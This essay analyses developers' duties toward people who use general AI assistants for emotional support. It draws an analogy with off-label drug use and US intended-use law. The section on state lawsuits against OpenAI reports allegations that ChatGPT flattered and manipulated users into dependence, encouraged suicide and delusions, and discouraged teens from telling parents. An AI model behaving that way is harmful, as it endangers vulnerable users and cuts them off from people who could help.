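# What Developers Owe Users Who Turn to General AI Assistants for Emotional Support

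## How general assistants came to be used for emotional support, and what "off-label" means

General assistants are AI chatbots that companies offer for many tasks, such as drafting a letter, fixing computer code or explaining a tax form. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People also talk to them for comfort, companionship, counselling or help in distress. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) describes Claude as "not designed for emotional support and connection", but counts the conversations in which people used it for those purposes.

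In medicine, off-label use means prescribing a drug for a purpose that regulators have not reviewed. Doctors have done this for decades, sometimes with good evidence and often without, and US law has had to work out what manufacturers owe the patients who take drugs this way. By analogy, an off-label use of an assistant is one that its developer neither offered nor tested it for. The analogy is loose in places, since no regulator approves a general assistant's uses and no doctor stands between the assistant and the user. It is still useful because medicine has long experience with popular but unreviewed uses of products already on sale.

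### What doctors may do with an approved drug

In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell a prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved both the drug and its labelling, which covers the packaging, the prescribing information for physicians and the patient brochures. The manufacturer must show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, which the labelling lists as an indication. Bodie (2021) explained to the US Congress in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* that the approval is specific to a condition, a population and a way of packaging and administering the drug. A doctor therefore goes off-label by prescribing the drug for a different illness, changing the dose, giving a child a drug the manufacturer tested only in adults, or continuing a treatment for years when its trial lasted eight weeks.

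Off-label prescribing is lawful because the FDA regulates drugs and manufacturers, while the states regulate clinicians. Once a drug is on the market, a licensed physician may prescribe it for any purpose, except in the few cases where the FDA has attached special conditions to its use.

Estimates of how often doctors prescribe drugs off-label vary widely with the method. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, in a 2006 study that Bodie cites, found that 21% of prescriptions by US office-based physicians were off-label and that 27% of those had strong scientific support, so about 15% of all prescriptions were for uses without such support. Eguale and colleagues found a lower rate, 12%, in Canadian primary care clinics in 2016, though it reached 25% for drugs that act on the central nervous system. Bradford, Turner and Williams used an econometric model and estimated a rate of 38% for the United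 States.

Off-label use is common in cancer care. Shea and colleagues compared the labels of 43 cancer drugs with the reference work that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, consults when deciding what to pay for. Of the 451 uses in that reference work, 56% were off-label, and the researchers judged 91% of those to be well accepted. The term means only that the FDA has not reviewed the evidence for a use, so an off-label use may have excellent evidence or none.

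Off-label prescribing persists partly because labels are slow and expensive to change. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* (Frost, Okun and colleagues, 2011) puts the cost of a late-stage trial at more than $26,000 per patient, and notes that a manufacturer whose drug already sells well for a new use may have no incentive to test it. Doctors may also prescribe off-label because the approved drug costs more, the approved treatments have failed, or there are none. Psychiatry often lacks approved treatments. The paper cites a comparison of drug labels with the standard American manual of mental disorders, in which 89% of the disorders had no approved medication.

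The same researchers looked at what members of PatientsLikeMe, an online community for people with chronic illnesses, reported about two drugs. Only 104 of 1,197 reports on amitriptyline, an antidepressant on sale since 1961, listed depression as the purpose. Most of the others concerned sleep, pain and various less common complaints. Among members with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor nerves, 88 of 220 took it because it dries the mouth, a side effect that helps people with excess saliva. For modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, 34 of 1,755 reports listed an approved purpose. These are volunteers with hard-to-treat conditions, so the proportions will not hold for patients in general, but they do show that a drug can be used mainly for purposes that are not on its label. Frost and colleagues thought patients were "extremely unlikely" to realise that the FDA had not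 evaluated their treatment for the purpose in question.

### How the use spread

The use of assistants for emotional support began as something like a side effect. Developers made assistants good at conversation so that people could give them tasks in ordinary language, and some users found they wanted the conversation itself.

Much of this use seems to have developed through habit. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. Meanwhile, work's share of messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to OpenAI data described in Axios's *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Purposes can also shift within one conversation. Anthropic noticed in its 2025 study that long coaching or counselling exchanges occasionally turned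 into companionship.

Convenience is the main reason users give for turning to a chatbot for emotional support. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed two groups in Belgium between October 2025 and March 2026. Of 73 students who had used chatbots this way, 63% cited constant availability, 47% said it was easier than talking to a real person, 33% valued anonymity, and 29% said they used chatbots for everything, including this. Cost mattered to 19%. It probably matters more to people outside a student population. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) mentions users who told Claude they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional. Their position is similar to that of patients who have no approved drug for their illness.

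Developers took some time to publicly discuss the use of their assistants for emotional support. In *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), Axios called Anthropic's June 2025 study the company's first formal acknowledgment of the practice.

### What people report in surveys

In surveys, many US adults report using AI for mental health support. Stade and colleagues, as summarised by Bernaerts and colleagues, found that 24% of a general sample of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of AI that underlies these chatbots) for this purpose. Ueda and colleagues found that 35% of the US adults they surveyed used AI tools for that purpose at least once a week. Weekly users should be fewer than people who have ever tried it, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Differences in wording, timing and recruitment may explain the gap, and neither figure should be treated as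 exact.

A third widely repeated figure, "nearly half", comes from a US survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues and is easy to misread. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with that survey, reports that 48.7% of participants who had a mental health diagnosis and already used language models said they used them for support or therapy-related goals. This figure excludes people with a diagnosis who don't use language models, so the share of all people with mental illness must be lower.

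The evidence on young people is thinner. In the Belgian survey, 73 of 181 first-year applied psychology students (about 40%) had used chatbots for mental health. Most of the 73 did so rarely, seven (about 4% of the 181) did so weekly, and none did so daily. Psychology students who earn course credit for joining a study of mental health chatbots are hardly typical of their age group, but the gap between 40% and 4% shows that asking only whether people have ever done something can make regular use seem more common than it is.

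Of the same students, 42 were or had been in psychological treatment, and 35 of those had not told their therapist about the chatbot. This reverses the usual situation with off-label drugs, where the professional knows the use is off-label and the patient does not.

### What developers count

Developers count conversations or messages rather than people, and the shares they report for emotional support are small. The best-known count comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

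In a 2025 study, Anthropic took about 4.5 million Claude conversations from two weeks in April of that year, removed requests to produce content, such as stories and blog posts, and used an AI classifier to find what it called affective conversations. It defined these as personal exchanges that arise from an emotional or psychological need, including interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay. They made up 2.9% of the total. Companionship and roleplay together came to less than 0.5%, and counselling to about 0.34%. Most of the 2.9% was advice and coaching, some of it about careers, so emotional support in a stricter sense made up a smaller share.

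A 2026 Anthropic study found that about 6% of conversations were requests for personal guidance, meaning that people asked what they themselves should do. This does not represent a doubling of the earlier figure, because the later study counted a different kind of conversation and kept only one per user. Health and wellness (27%) and careers (26%) made up more than half of the guidance requests, followed by relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Relationships and personal development, the categories nearest to emotional support, accounted for about 1% of all conversations in the study, but that share excludes people whose distress was about their health or their debts.

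OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. The October update of its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and sorts them into asking, doing and expressing. A message counts as "expressing" only if the user voices views or feelings without seeking any information or action.

### Why the two kinds of figure differ

Most of the gap is arithmetic. Suppose that 100 people send 100 messages each, and that 24 of them send eight messages apiece about their feelings or relationships while the other 76 send none. Then 24% of the people have used the assistant for emotional support, and 192 of the 10,000 messages, or 1.9%, concern it. Those happen to be the figures from Stade and colleagues and from OpenAI. More generally, if everyone sends the same number of messages,

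share of messages = share of people × average share of those people's messages.

If people who use the assistant for work send more messages than everyone else, emotional support makes up an even smaller share of messages, but the share of people who seek it stays the same.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured both how many people used ChatGPT as a companion and how much of their use this made up. It drew on the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. A language model labelled each exchange according to whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an advisor or a companion. By mid-2025 nearly 70% of participants had at least one companion exchange in a given month, up from around 40% in May 2024, but such exchanges made up on average only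 9.1% of a participant's total. The 70% figure is a poor estimate for the general public, because every participant had at least 100 conversations and the "companion" label covered any social or empathetic interaction and a good deal of roleplay. The labels also matched human judgement only 72% of the time. These weaknesses do not affect the comparison between the two figures, which differ almost eightfold even though they come from the same people and the same labels.

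People with symptoms of depression still talk to ChatGPT mostly about things other than mental health. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 766 users who had also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Among the 195 whose scores indicated at least moderate symptoms, mental health was the topic of 5.7% of conversations on average, against 3.1% for the rest. They also had a larger share of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%), though the data don't show why. These differences would be hard to see in a developer's overall usage figures.

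The other part of the gap comes from classification. Survey respondents decide for themselves whether a conversation was support, whereas a developer's classifier labels it from the text, often by topic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's paper, analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth in every country over three years. Among 449 people whom the researchers could follow over time, the share rose by 13.7 percentage points on average between each person's first three active months and their last three, so new users cannot explain all of the rise.

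One of the researchers then read 400 of these expressive conversations in full. Almost none only expressed feelings. A user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. OpenAI's definition counts the closing question as asking rather than expressing, and a topic classifier could file similar exchanges under health, religion or money. Anthropic found something similar when it checked its own categories. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that about 14% of the conversations that seemed emotionally significant to the user fell outside every affective category, and many of these were requests for medical information.

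This doesn't show that a fifth of ChatGPT use is emotional support, because expressive conversations also include greetings and religious reflection, the participants were online gig workers, and a single reader's judgment is a limited check. Still, the developers' percentages are probably closer to a minimum than to a midpoint.

The estimate that 21% of US prescriptions are off-label counts prescriptions, not patients, so it should be compared with the 1.9% or 2.9%, not the 24%. By that measure, emotional support is a much smaller share of assistant use than off-label use is of drug use. But developers owe duties to people, and even a small percentage of a very large product's use involves many people. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 50 million messages. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that over a million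 users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, which is roughly one user in 800.

### Three kinds of product

News coverage often groups together products that raise different questions. A general assistant isn't designed to provide a particular relationship or treatment. In the Belgian survey, 96% of the students and 87% of the general sample had used ChatGPT, a general assistant, for mental health support, while only seven of the 276 people in the general sample had used Replika, an app built for companionship.

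Customised personas are characters that a company or a user creates on top of a language model, with a name, a history and a way of speaking. Character.AI is a platform for them. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts and the descriptions users write for their characters, identifies two main uses, intimate roleplay and storytelling, which often overlap. Many such personas are companion chatbots, which sustain a social relationship with the user, although each statute defines the term differently.

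Purpose-built therapy products are chatbots whose makers offer them for psychological support. Older ones such as Woebot and Wysa mainly followed scripted decision trees. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, was trained on cognitive behavioural techniques and generates its own replies. Its developers tested it in a randomised trial.

Emotional support is the labelled use of a therapy product, so one can check the maker's claims directly against the evidence. A companion persona offers a relationship, not a treatment, so relying on it as a therapist is off-label. With a general assistant, all emotional support use is off-label, at least if one takes the developer's description of the product at face value. Users can move easily between these categories, since they can ask a general assistant to play a character or a counsellor in a single sentence.

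### Four possible duties

Bodie suggested that Congress could respond to off-label drug use with disclosure to patients, better data collection and more clinical research. The FDA can already restrict how doctors prescribe certain risky medicines. Similar measures are possible for assistants. Detection is a duty to find out how many people use the assistant for emotional support, and to notice when one of them is in danger. Disclosure is a duty to tell those users what the assistant cannot do and what nobody has tested. Restriction is a duty to limit or prevent that use, for everyone or for groups such as children. Study is a duty to investigate how the use affects people over time, as manufacturers do in postmarketing studies of drugs.

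## The view that developers answer for the uses they promote

One view is that what developers owe people who confide in general assistants depends on what the developers have promised. A company controls its product's name, its advertisements and the claims it makes, but not what customers type. On this view, a developer that offers its assistant for comfort or counselling should have evidence that the assistant is good at those things. A developer that offers a tool for writing and coding has made no such promise, so it owes people who use the tool for emotional support no more than it owes anyone else.

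The argument rests on practical concerns as well as control. A company can check its own claims, but nobody can list in advance everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot. Duties based on knowledge alone could also discourage companies from learning how people use their products. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish figures on emotional conversations, might stop collecting them if doing so created new legal obligations. Many unplanned uses also turn out well. Cancer patients could have lost well-accepted treatments if drug manufacturers had been required to test or prevent every off-label use.

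Some commenters on the FDA's 2021 revision of its "intended use" rules made a similar case. One argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of what a manufacturer intends. Another objected that a doctor's use of a product is not "under the control of the firm". In its replies (Federal Register, 2021), the FDA accepted only part of this. A manufacturer does not answer for every use it knows about, but it can answer for some that it never openly claimed.

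### How US law works out what a manufacturer intends

In US law, a product's intended use determines whether it is a medical product and, if so, what the manufacturer must prove before selling it. The FDA does not regulate liquid silicone sold for industrial purposes. But when a clinic operator injected it into people to change their figures, the government prosecuted, and its evidence included what the operator had told them the silicone would do.

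The US Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) defines intended use in nearly the same words for drugs (21 CFR 201.128) and for medical devices, which can include software (21 CFR 801.4). Both definitions refer to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling, or of their representatives. Because the test is objective, what these people privately meant, or say they meant, does not settle the intended use. In two criminal trials that the FDA cites, judges told the jury to consider what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information.

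That information consists of what the responsible people say and write, how they have designed or composed the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. The circumstances can include their knowledge that someone is offering or using the product for a purpose absent from its labelling and advertising. If the evidence points to a use the FDA has not approved, the manufacturer may be guilty of selling an unapproved drug, or a "misbranded" one because the labelling lacks adequate directions for that use.

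A distributor or seller can also intend a different use for a product than the manufacturer does, and must then supply labelling for that use. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that adds instructions to a general model and sells the result as a counselling app. By the same reasoning, that company would answer for the counselling, and the model's developer would not unless it had encouraged the venture.

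### Why the FDA looks beyond claims

One of the FDA's reasons for rejecting a test that looked only at claims was the wording of the statute. In a tobacco case in 2000, four dissenting Supreme Court justices pointed out that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". The majority left the question open, and lower courts have repeatedly considered any relevant evidence.

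The more practical reason is that a claims-only test would be easy to evade. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic drugs as incense and bath salts labeled "not for human consumption". The defendants knew that customers bought the products to get high, and a jury convicted them all. In another case, a man sold an ingredient of cough medicine for recreational use, and five of his customers died in the four months his company operated. Because the ingredient was not a controlled substance, the government relied on the FDA's authority over drugs, so it had to show what use he intended for the product.

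One commenter suggested that the FDA could instead deal with such products after they went on sale, by collecting and publishing information about their risks. The FDA replied that Congress had required review before sale partly because later penalties do not prevent the first injuries.

These cases involve sellers who were hiding what they were doing, so we can learn less from them about an honest company whose product has many uses. Another commenter warned that treating design as evidence of intent would discourage such products. The FDA disagreed and gave the example of device software with a function that the manufacturer has locked. The FDA may not review that function, but the manufacturer must obtain any necessary clearance before unlocking it. General assistants come with the capacity for long personal conversations already unlocked, because that capacity also makes them useful for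 everything else.

### The knowledge proviso

Until 2021, both regulations required a manufacturer that knew of an unapproved use to provide adequate labelling for it. Read literally, this meant that knowing about a use was enough to create a duty. The FDA proposed deleting this requirement in 2015, then in 2017 issued a version based on the "totality of the evidence". Industry groups petitioned against this as a new and unsupported legal standard, and the FDA never brought it into force. The present version took effect on 1 September 2021.

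Under the regulation on drugs, the FDA will not conclude that a firm intends an unapproved use of an approved drug "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health professionals prescribe or use the drug that way. The regulation on devices has a matching clause.

The word "solely" matters because, although a manufacturer's knowledge of an off-label use cannot establish intent by itself, it can strengthen a case that also rests on the manufacturer's sales methods or the product's design. One commenter asked the FDA to remove the word because it implies that knowledge could count alongside other evidence, and the FDA kept it for that reason.

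It is doubtful that a chatbot could rely on the proviso, because the FDA tied it to the judgment that doctors and other professionals exercise for individual patients, and a footnote in the Federal Register excludes products that have no lawful medical use. But the proviso's underlying principle, that knowing about a use is different from seeking it, is the strongest support in drug law for the view that duties should follow promotion.

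### What off-label promotion has cost drug companies

Neurontin is the best-known example of a drug promoted for unapproved uses. The FDA approved it in December 1993 only for people with epilepsy who were already taking another drug for it. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, promoted it for pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and several other conditions. The company also promoted it for bipolar disorder, despite a study in which a placebo did as well or better, and as the sole treatment for epilepsy, a use the FDA had specifically rejected.

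Warner-Lambert paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" that involved little consulting, some of them in Hawaii or at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. It sent out "medical liaisons" who often falsely presented themselves as scientific experts. At least once, when it expected a speaker to be critical, it planted people in the audience to ask questions that would make the drug look better. It chose not to seek approval for the new uses, because approval might have helped cheaper generic versions compete with a successor drug it was developing.

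The company pleaded guilty to two offences and paid $430 million, including a $240 million criminal fine. It paid $83.6 million to the federal government and $68.4 million to the states for losses to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The remaining $38 million went to the states for harm to consumers. The California Attorney General (2004) said this sum resolved allegations of deceptive marketing, and $28 million of it went towards a programme to educate doctors and consumers about the drug.

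Studies at the time found that more than 90% of Neurontin prescriptions were off-label, according to KFF Health News' *Pfizer Settles Neurontin Medicaid Fraud Case for $430 Million*. The Department of Justice accepted that illegal marketing did not account for all of these sales. This is a problem for any rule about promotion, because once a use is common, it is hard to tell which customers the company persuaded and which would have come anyway.

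GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 settlement was much larger, at $3 billion, and covered more than off-label promotion, although it is often described as a penalty for that. According to the Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, about $757 million in criminal penalties concerned the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin, and $1.043 billion in civil payments covered off-label promotion of several drugs and kickbacks to doctors. Together these were about three-fifths of the total. Most of the rest related to the diabetes drug Avandia, for which the company had failed to report safety data and had allegedly made misleading claims. The remaining $300 million settled allegations about pricing.

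The Paxil allegations are the most relevant here because they concern distressed young people. The government alleged that from 1998 to 2003 GlaxoSmithKline promoted Paxil for depression in patients under 18, for whom the FDA had never approved it. It also alleged that the company helped prepare and distribute a journal article that reported a failed trial as a success, and that it did not release data from two other trials that also failed to show a benefit. In 2004 the labels of Paxil and other antidepressants gained a prominent warning that the drugs may increase suicidal thinking and behaviour in young patients. The company pleaded guilty to misbranding Paxil, though most of the civil claims remained allegations.

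In both cases the companies did much more than know about a use. They paid for it to spread and misrepresented the evidence.

### Truthful speech about unapproved uses

The law is less settled when a company's statements are true. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, told doctors about unapproved uses of Xyrem, a drug for narcolepsy. A jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce, a misdemeanour, but in December 2012 the federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction by two votes to one (Chin, *United States v. Caronia*).

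The government argued that Caronia's words were only evidence of the use for which he and the company intended the drug, and Judge Livingston agreed in her dissent, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Conviction for Truthful Off-Label Promotion of FDA-Approved Drug*. But the majority thought the government had in effect prosecuted him for speaking. It held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not allow prosecution under the drug statute for "speech promoting the lawful, off-label use of an FDA-approved drug", as quoted in *Federal Appeals Court Strikes Down Criminal Conviction for Off-Label Drug Promotion* (2012).

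This ruling does not protect false or misleading promotion. In a 2015 case about another drug, Judge Engelmayer noted that Caronia's promotion had been entirely truthful and non-misleading, so Warner-Lambert could not have relied on the ruling to defend false statements about bipolar disorder. The appeals court that issued it also later confirmed that prosecutors may still use promotional speech as evidence of intent, and courts elsewhere have taken that approach. The FDA relied on these decisions in 2021 when it kept companies' statements among its evidence of intended use.

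In January 2025 the FDA published final guidance on what firms may tell health professionals about unapproved uses of approved products. A firm may share journal articles, clinical guidelines and reference texts. It may also prepare its own presentation of an article's findings if it supplies the article. The studies behind this material should be scientifically sound. The firm should state that the FDA has not approved the use, describe the approved uses and the known risks, and explain the weaknesses of the evidence. It should also keep this material separate from its advertising and avoid sales techniques such as celebrity endorsements and gifts. If a firm follows this advice, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication by itself as evidence of a new intended use.

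The guidance applies to communications with professionals, who can be expected to read a study critically, and not to advertising aimed at patients. A developer could use the same method when briefing therapists on how their clients use chatbots. Presenting the same information in an advertisement aimed at lonely people would be much harder to defend, even if every sentence in it were true.

### Liability for inducing careless use

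Prosecutions bring money to governments but usually not to injured patients. Patients who sue often lose, either because courts treat the promotion as protected speech or because federal labelling law overrides ("preempts") their state-law claims. In *Off-Label Inducement*, Simon (2026) proposes a new basis for such suits. He describes a case involving Cordarone, a drug approved as a last resort for two heart rhythm conditions. A manufacturer promoted it as a first choice, and a doctor prescribed it that way. The patient died of complications, and the court ruled against the claim.

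Under Simon's proposal, a manufacturer would be liable if it promoted an off-label use that it knew a doctor or other provider would be negligent to adopt. A looser version would require only that the manufacturer should have known this. The promotion must have encouraged or helped the provider to adopt the use, and caused the provider to do so. The provider must in fact have been negligent, and the patient must have been injured as a result.

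Simon bases this on an existing principle of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which someone who substantially encourages another person's wrongful act can share responsibility for it. In some courts, the more clearly the encourager knew the act was wrongful, the less encouragement a claimant has to prove. Simon argues that the approach would avoid both usual obstacles because the claim would rest on medical negligence rather than on the drug's label, and the speech would be encouraging unlawful conduct.

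He also argues that private suits are needed because the deterrent effect of public ones is uncertain. One study he cites estimated that $1.9 billion in whistleblower settlements had deterred $19 billion in false claims to Medicare, but its evidence on off-label promotion was weak. A study of Neurontin found that prosecution did not deter off-label use, though prescriptions fell after the settlement. Another found no reduction in off-label prescribing of the antipsychotic olanzapine.

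Under Simon's theory, a manufacturer shares responsibility for a professional's negligence. The theory does not transfer directly to general assistants, because people who confide in ChatGPT usually do so without a professional. It could apply if a developer's sales staff persuaded a clinic to hand patients over to an assistant that was unfit for the purpose. His comparison with copyright is a little closer. Courts have held distributors of file-sharing software liable for encouraging customers to infringe copyright, even though the customers did the copying. But those customers were breaking the law, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for comfort has done nothing wrong, so that person's claim would have to rest on the developer's own conduct.

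### What would count as promoting emotional support

No regulator has listed the statements or features that would count as promoting a general assistant for emotional support, but the FDA's examples for drugs and devices allow a reasonable guess. The first two columns below come from the Federal Register, and the third is an extrapolation.

| Kind of evidence | Medical example | Possible equivalent for an assistant |
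|---|---|---|
| Express claim | Honey sold as a cure for various diseases | An advertisement stating that the assistant relieves anxiety |
| Name | A device called "CardioCalm" | A mode called "Therapist" or "Confidant" |
| Hidden description | Keywords in the code of a seller's web page | App store keywords such as "someone to talk to" |
| Design | A stent (a tube that holds a vessel or duct open) sized for a use other than the stated one | A voice that professes affection, or unprompted messages asking how the user feels |
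| Choice of customers | Repeated sales visits to doctors whose patients are outside the approved group | Advertisements aimed at people searching for a counsellor |

An express claim to relieve anxiety is the easiest case. A promise of company or a sympathetic ear is harder, because it is not obviously a promise to treat an illness and might fall outside medical law. But it is still a claim about emotional support, and on the view that duties follow from claims, the developer should be able to back it up.

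Design is the most contested kind of evidence about what a developer wants. A warm voice and a memory for personal details make an assistant more pleasant to use for planning a holiday as well as for discussing a divorce, so they are weak evidence. A feature with hardly any purpose except to deepen a relationship is stronger evidence. The FDA reasons in much the same way when a device's design doesn't match its stated use, though it weighs design together with all the other evidence.

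Remarks by executives could count too, since the regulations cover oral and written statements by a company's representatives. When OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which a man falls in love with his AI assistant. The post is weak evidence on its own, but it would be harder to dismiss alongside advertisements on the same theme.

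Disclaimers offer companies limited protection. Courts have disregarded "not for drug use" and "for research only" when everything else about a sale indicated otherwise, and one appeals court wrote that "self-serving labels" cannot mask a seller's true intent. A notice that an assistant is no substitute for a therapist would do little to protect a developer whose advertisements showed people using it as one. Anthropic's statement that it did not design Claude for emotional support deserves weight to the extent that Claude's design and marketing are consistent with it.

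The FDA said it would not treat a firm's safety warnings to health professionals about an unapproved use as evidence that the firm intended that use. If the same principle applied to assistants, a developer could tell distressed users what its product can't do without being treated as having promoted it for emotional support. The view that duties follow promotion would permit such a warning but would not require one from a developer that hadn't promoted that use.

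### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. They relied mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids businesses to deceive customers, whether or not the product is a medical device. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages.

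The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products, particularly to parents. They also dispute its claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, and allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. As evidence that OpenAI made itself look safer than it was, they cite the age ratings it gave its app, its largely abandoned non-profit status and its pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. A second set of legal claims concerns the collection of children's data.

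The states also cite the product's design as evidence. They allege that OpenAI used the sycophancy of some of its models, meaning their tendency to agree with and flatter users, and the models' imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, keep them engaged and make them dependent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

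In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT but conceded that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI cited parental controls and break reminders, and it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also called for policies that apply to the whole industry. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who joined litigation against Meta in 2023.

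According to Levy, the company added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures don't refute the allegation, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it, and an average of under 15 minutes could include a few who spend hours.

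The states' main charge does not depend on OpenAI having promoted ChatGPT for emotional support. A general claim that a product is safe covers whatever people ordinarily do with it, including things the company never suggested. The view that a developer's duties follow from its claims therefore applies more widely than it first appears to. A developer that never mentions comfort or counselling may still have to justify its assurances to parents whose children use the product for both.

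The states still have to prove that OpenAI made the claims, that they were misleading and that each state's law forbids them. Florida brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims and could rule differently. Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of other suits over injuries. The states have some reason to expect more than money if they succeed, since Meta agreed in August to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

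A developer could also respond by no longer calling its assistant safe, removing the suggestive names and advertising it only for spreadsheets and code. That would meet most of the duties that follow from promotion, but it probably wouldn't much change how often people use the assistant for emotional support. The main attraction for the Belgian students was that a chatbot is always available, which people can discover without advertising.

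## The view that knowing of a use creates a duty to warn and to design for it

On a second view, a developer has duties to users who confide in its assistant once it knows that this use is common and risky, even if none of its advertising hints at comfort or company. Its own usage data can show that people confide in the assistant. Once the developer also knows the risk, saying nothing is a choice, and it is responsible for that choice. It should therefore warn users about the risk and, if it can do so at reasonable cost, make the product safer for them.

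The main argument for this view is that developers can learn things their users can't. A person who confides in ChatGPT sees only their own conversations, which may have gone well for weeks. OpenAI can look across millions of conversations and count how often its model flatters people or misses signs of danger. It can share some of that knowledge by warning users, which takes little effort.

Supporters of the promotion view worry that companies will stop collecting such data if knowledge makes them liable. Negligence law partly addresses this worry because developers are judged by what a reasonably careful company would have known. They can't escape liability simply by not looking, though they may still prefer not to put what they know in writing.

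### Drug warnings about unapproved uses

US drug law already applies something like this view to warnings. Two provisions of 21 CFR 201.57, which lists what a prescription drug's label must contain, deal with uses the FDA has not approved (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017).

Paragraph (c)(6)(i) allows the FDA to require a specific warning when doctors commonly prescribe a drug for a condition outside its approved uses and that use carries a "clinically significant risk or hazard". The FDA can require this whether or not the manufacturer encouraged the use. The paragraph relies on a part of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act under which a label can be misleading because of what it omits, for example the consequences of using a product in a "customary or usual" way.

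The paragraph also sets a low threshold of proof for warnings in general. A manufacturer must add a warning about a significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if nobody has definitely established that the drug causes it. The standard is stricter for contraindications, the situations in which a patient should not take the drug at all. The manufacturer must list known hazards as contraindications and leave out theoretical ones.

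Under paragraph (c)(2)(ii), which concerns effectiveness, the FDA may require a statement that evidence is lacking for a use if two conditions are met. First, the use must be common, or people must commonly believe that the drug works for it. Second, most of the evidence must show that the drug is ineffective for that use or that its benefits do not generally outweigh its risks, so a common use that nobody has studied does not qualify.

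Neither provision conflicts with the knowledge proviso, which concerns whether a manufacturer needs approval for a use. Whether the label needs a warning depends on how common and how dangerous the use is, so a company can owe patients a warning about a use it never sought.

### What a notice for an assistant might say

A drug warning under (c)(6)(i) describes the hazard, any limits on use that follow from it, and what to do if it occurs. A notice for a general assistant on the same pattern might read:

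> Many people talk to this assistant about loneliness, grief or distress. Its developer did not design it for this. It may agree with false or harmful beliefs, and it may not recognise that you are in danger. Do not rely on it in a crisis. Contact emergency services, a crisis line or someone you trust.

A notice modelled on (c)(2)(ii) would be shorter:

> The developer has not established that talking to this assistant relieves depression, anxiety or any other condition.

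The drug standard for risk warnings would require reasonable evidence that the assistant contributes to harm, which is more than a set of lawsuits but less than proof. A drug label must also state how often a serious reaction occurs, if the manufacturer knows the rate and it matters for safe use. An assistant's developer would probably have to admit that it doesn't know how often serious harm occurs.

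The statement about missing evidence goes further than drug law, because it would apply to a use that is merely untested. There is still a reasonable case for it. A drug's label lists the approved uses, and the manufacturer may not hint at others elsewhere in the label, so a doctor who reads it can see which uses are missing. General assistants come with no such list, so a user can't infer anything from the fact that emotional support isn't mentioned.

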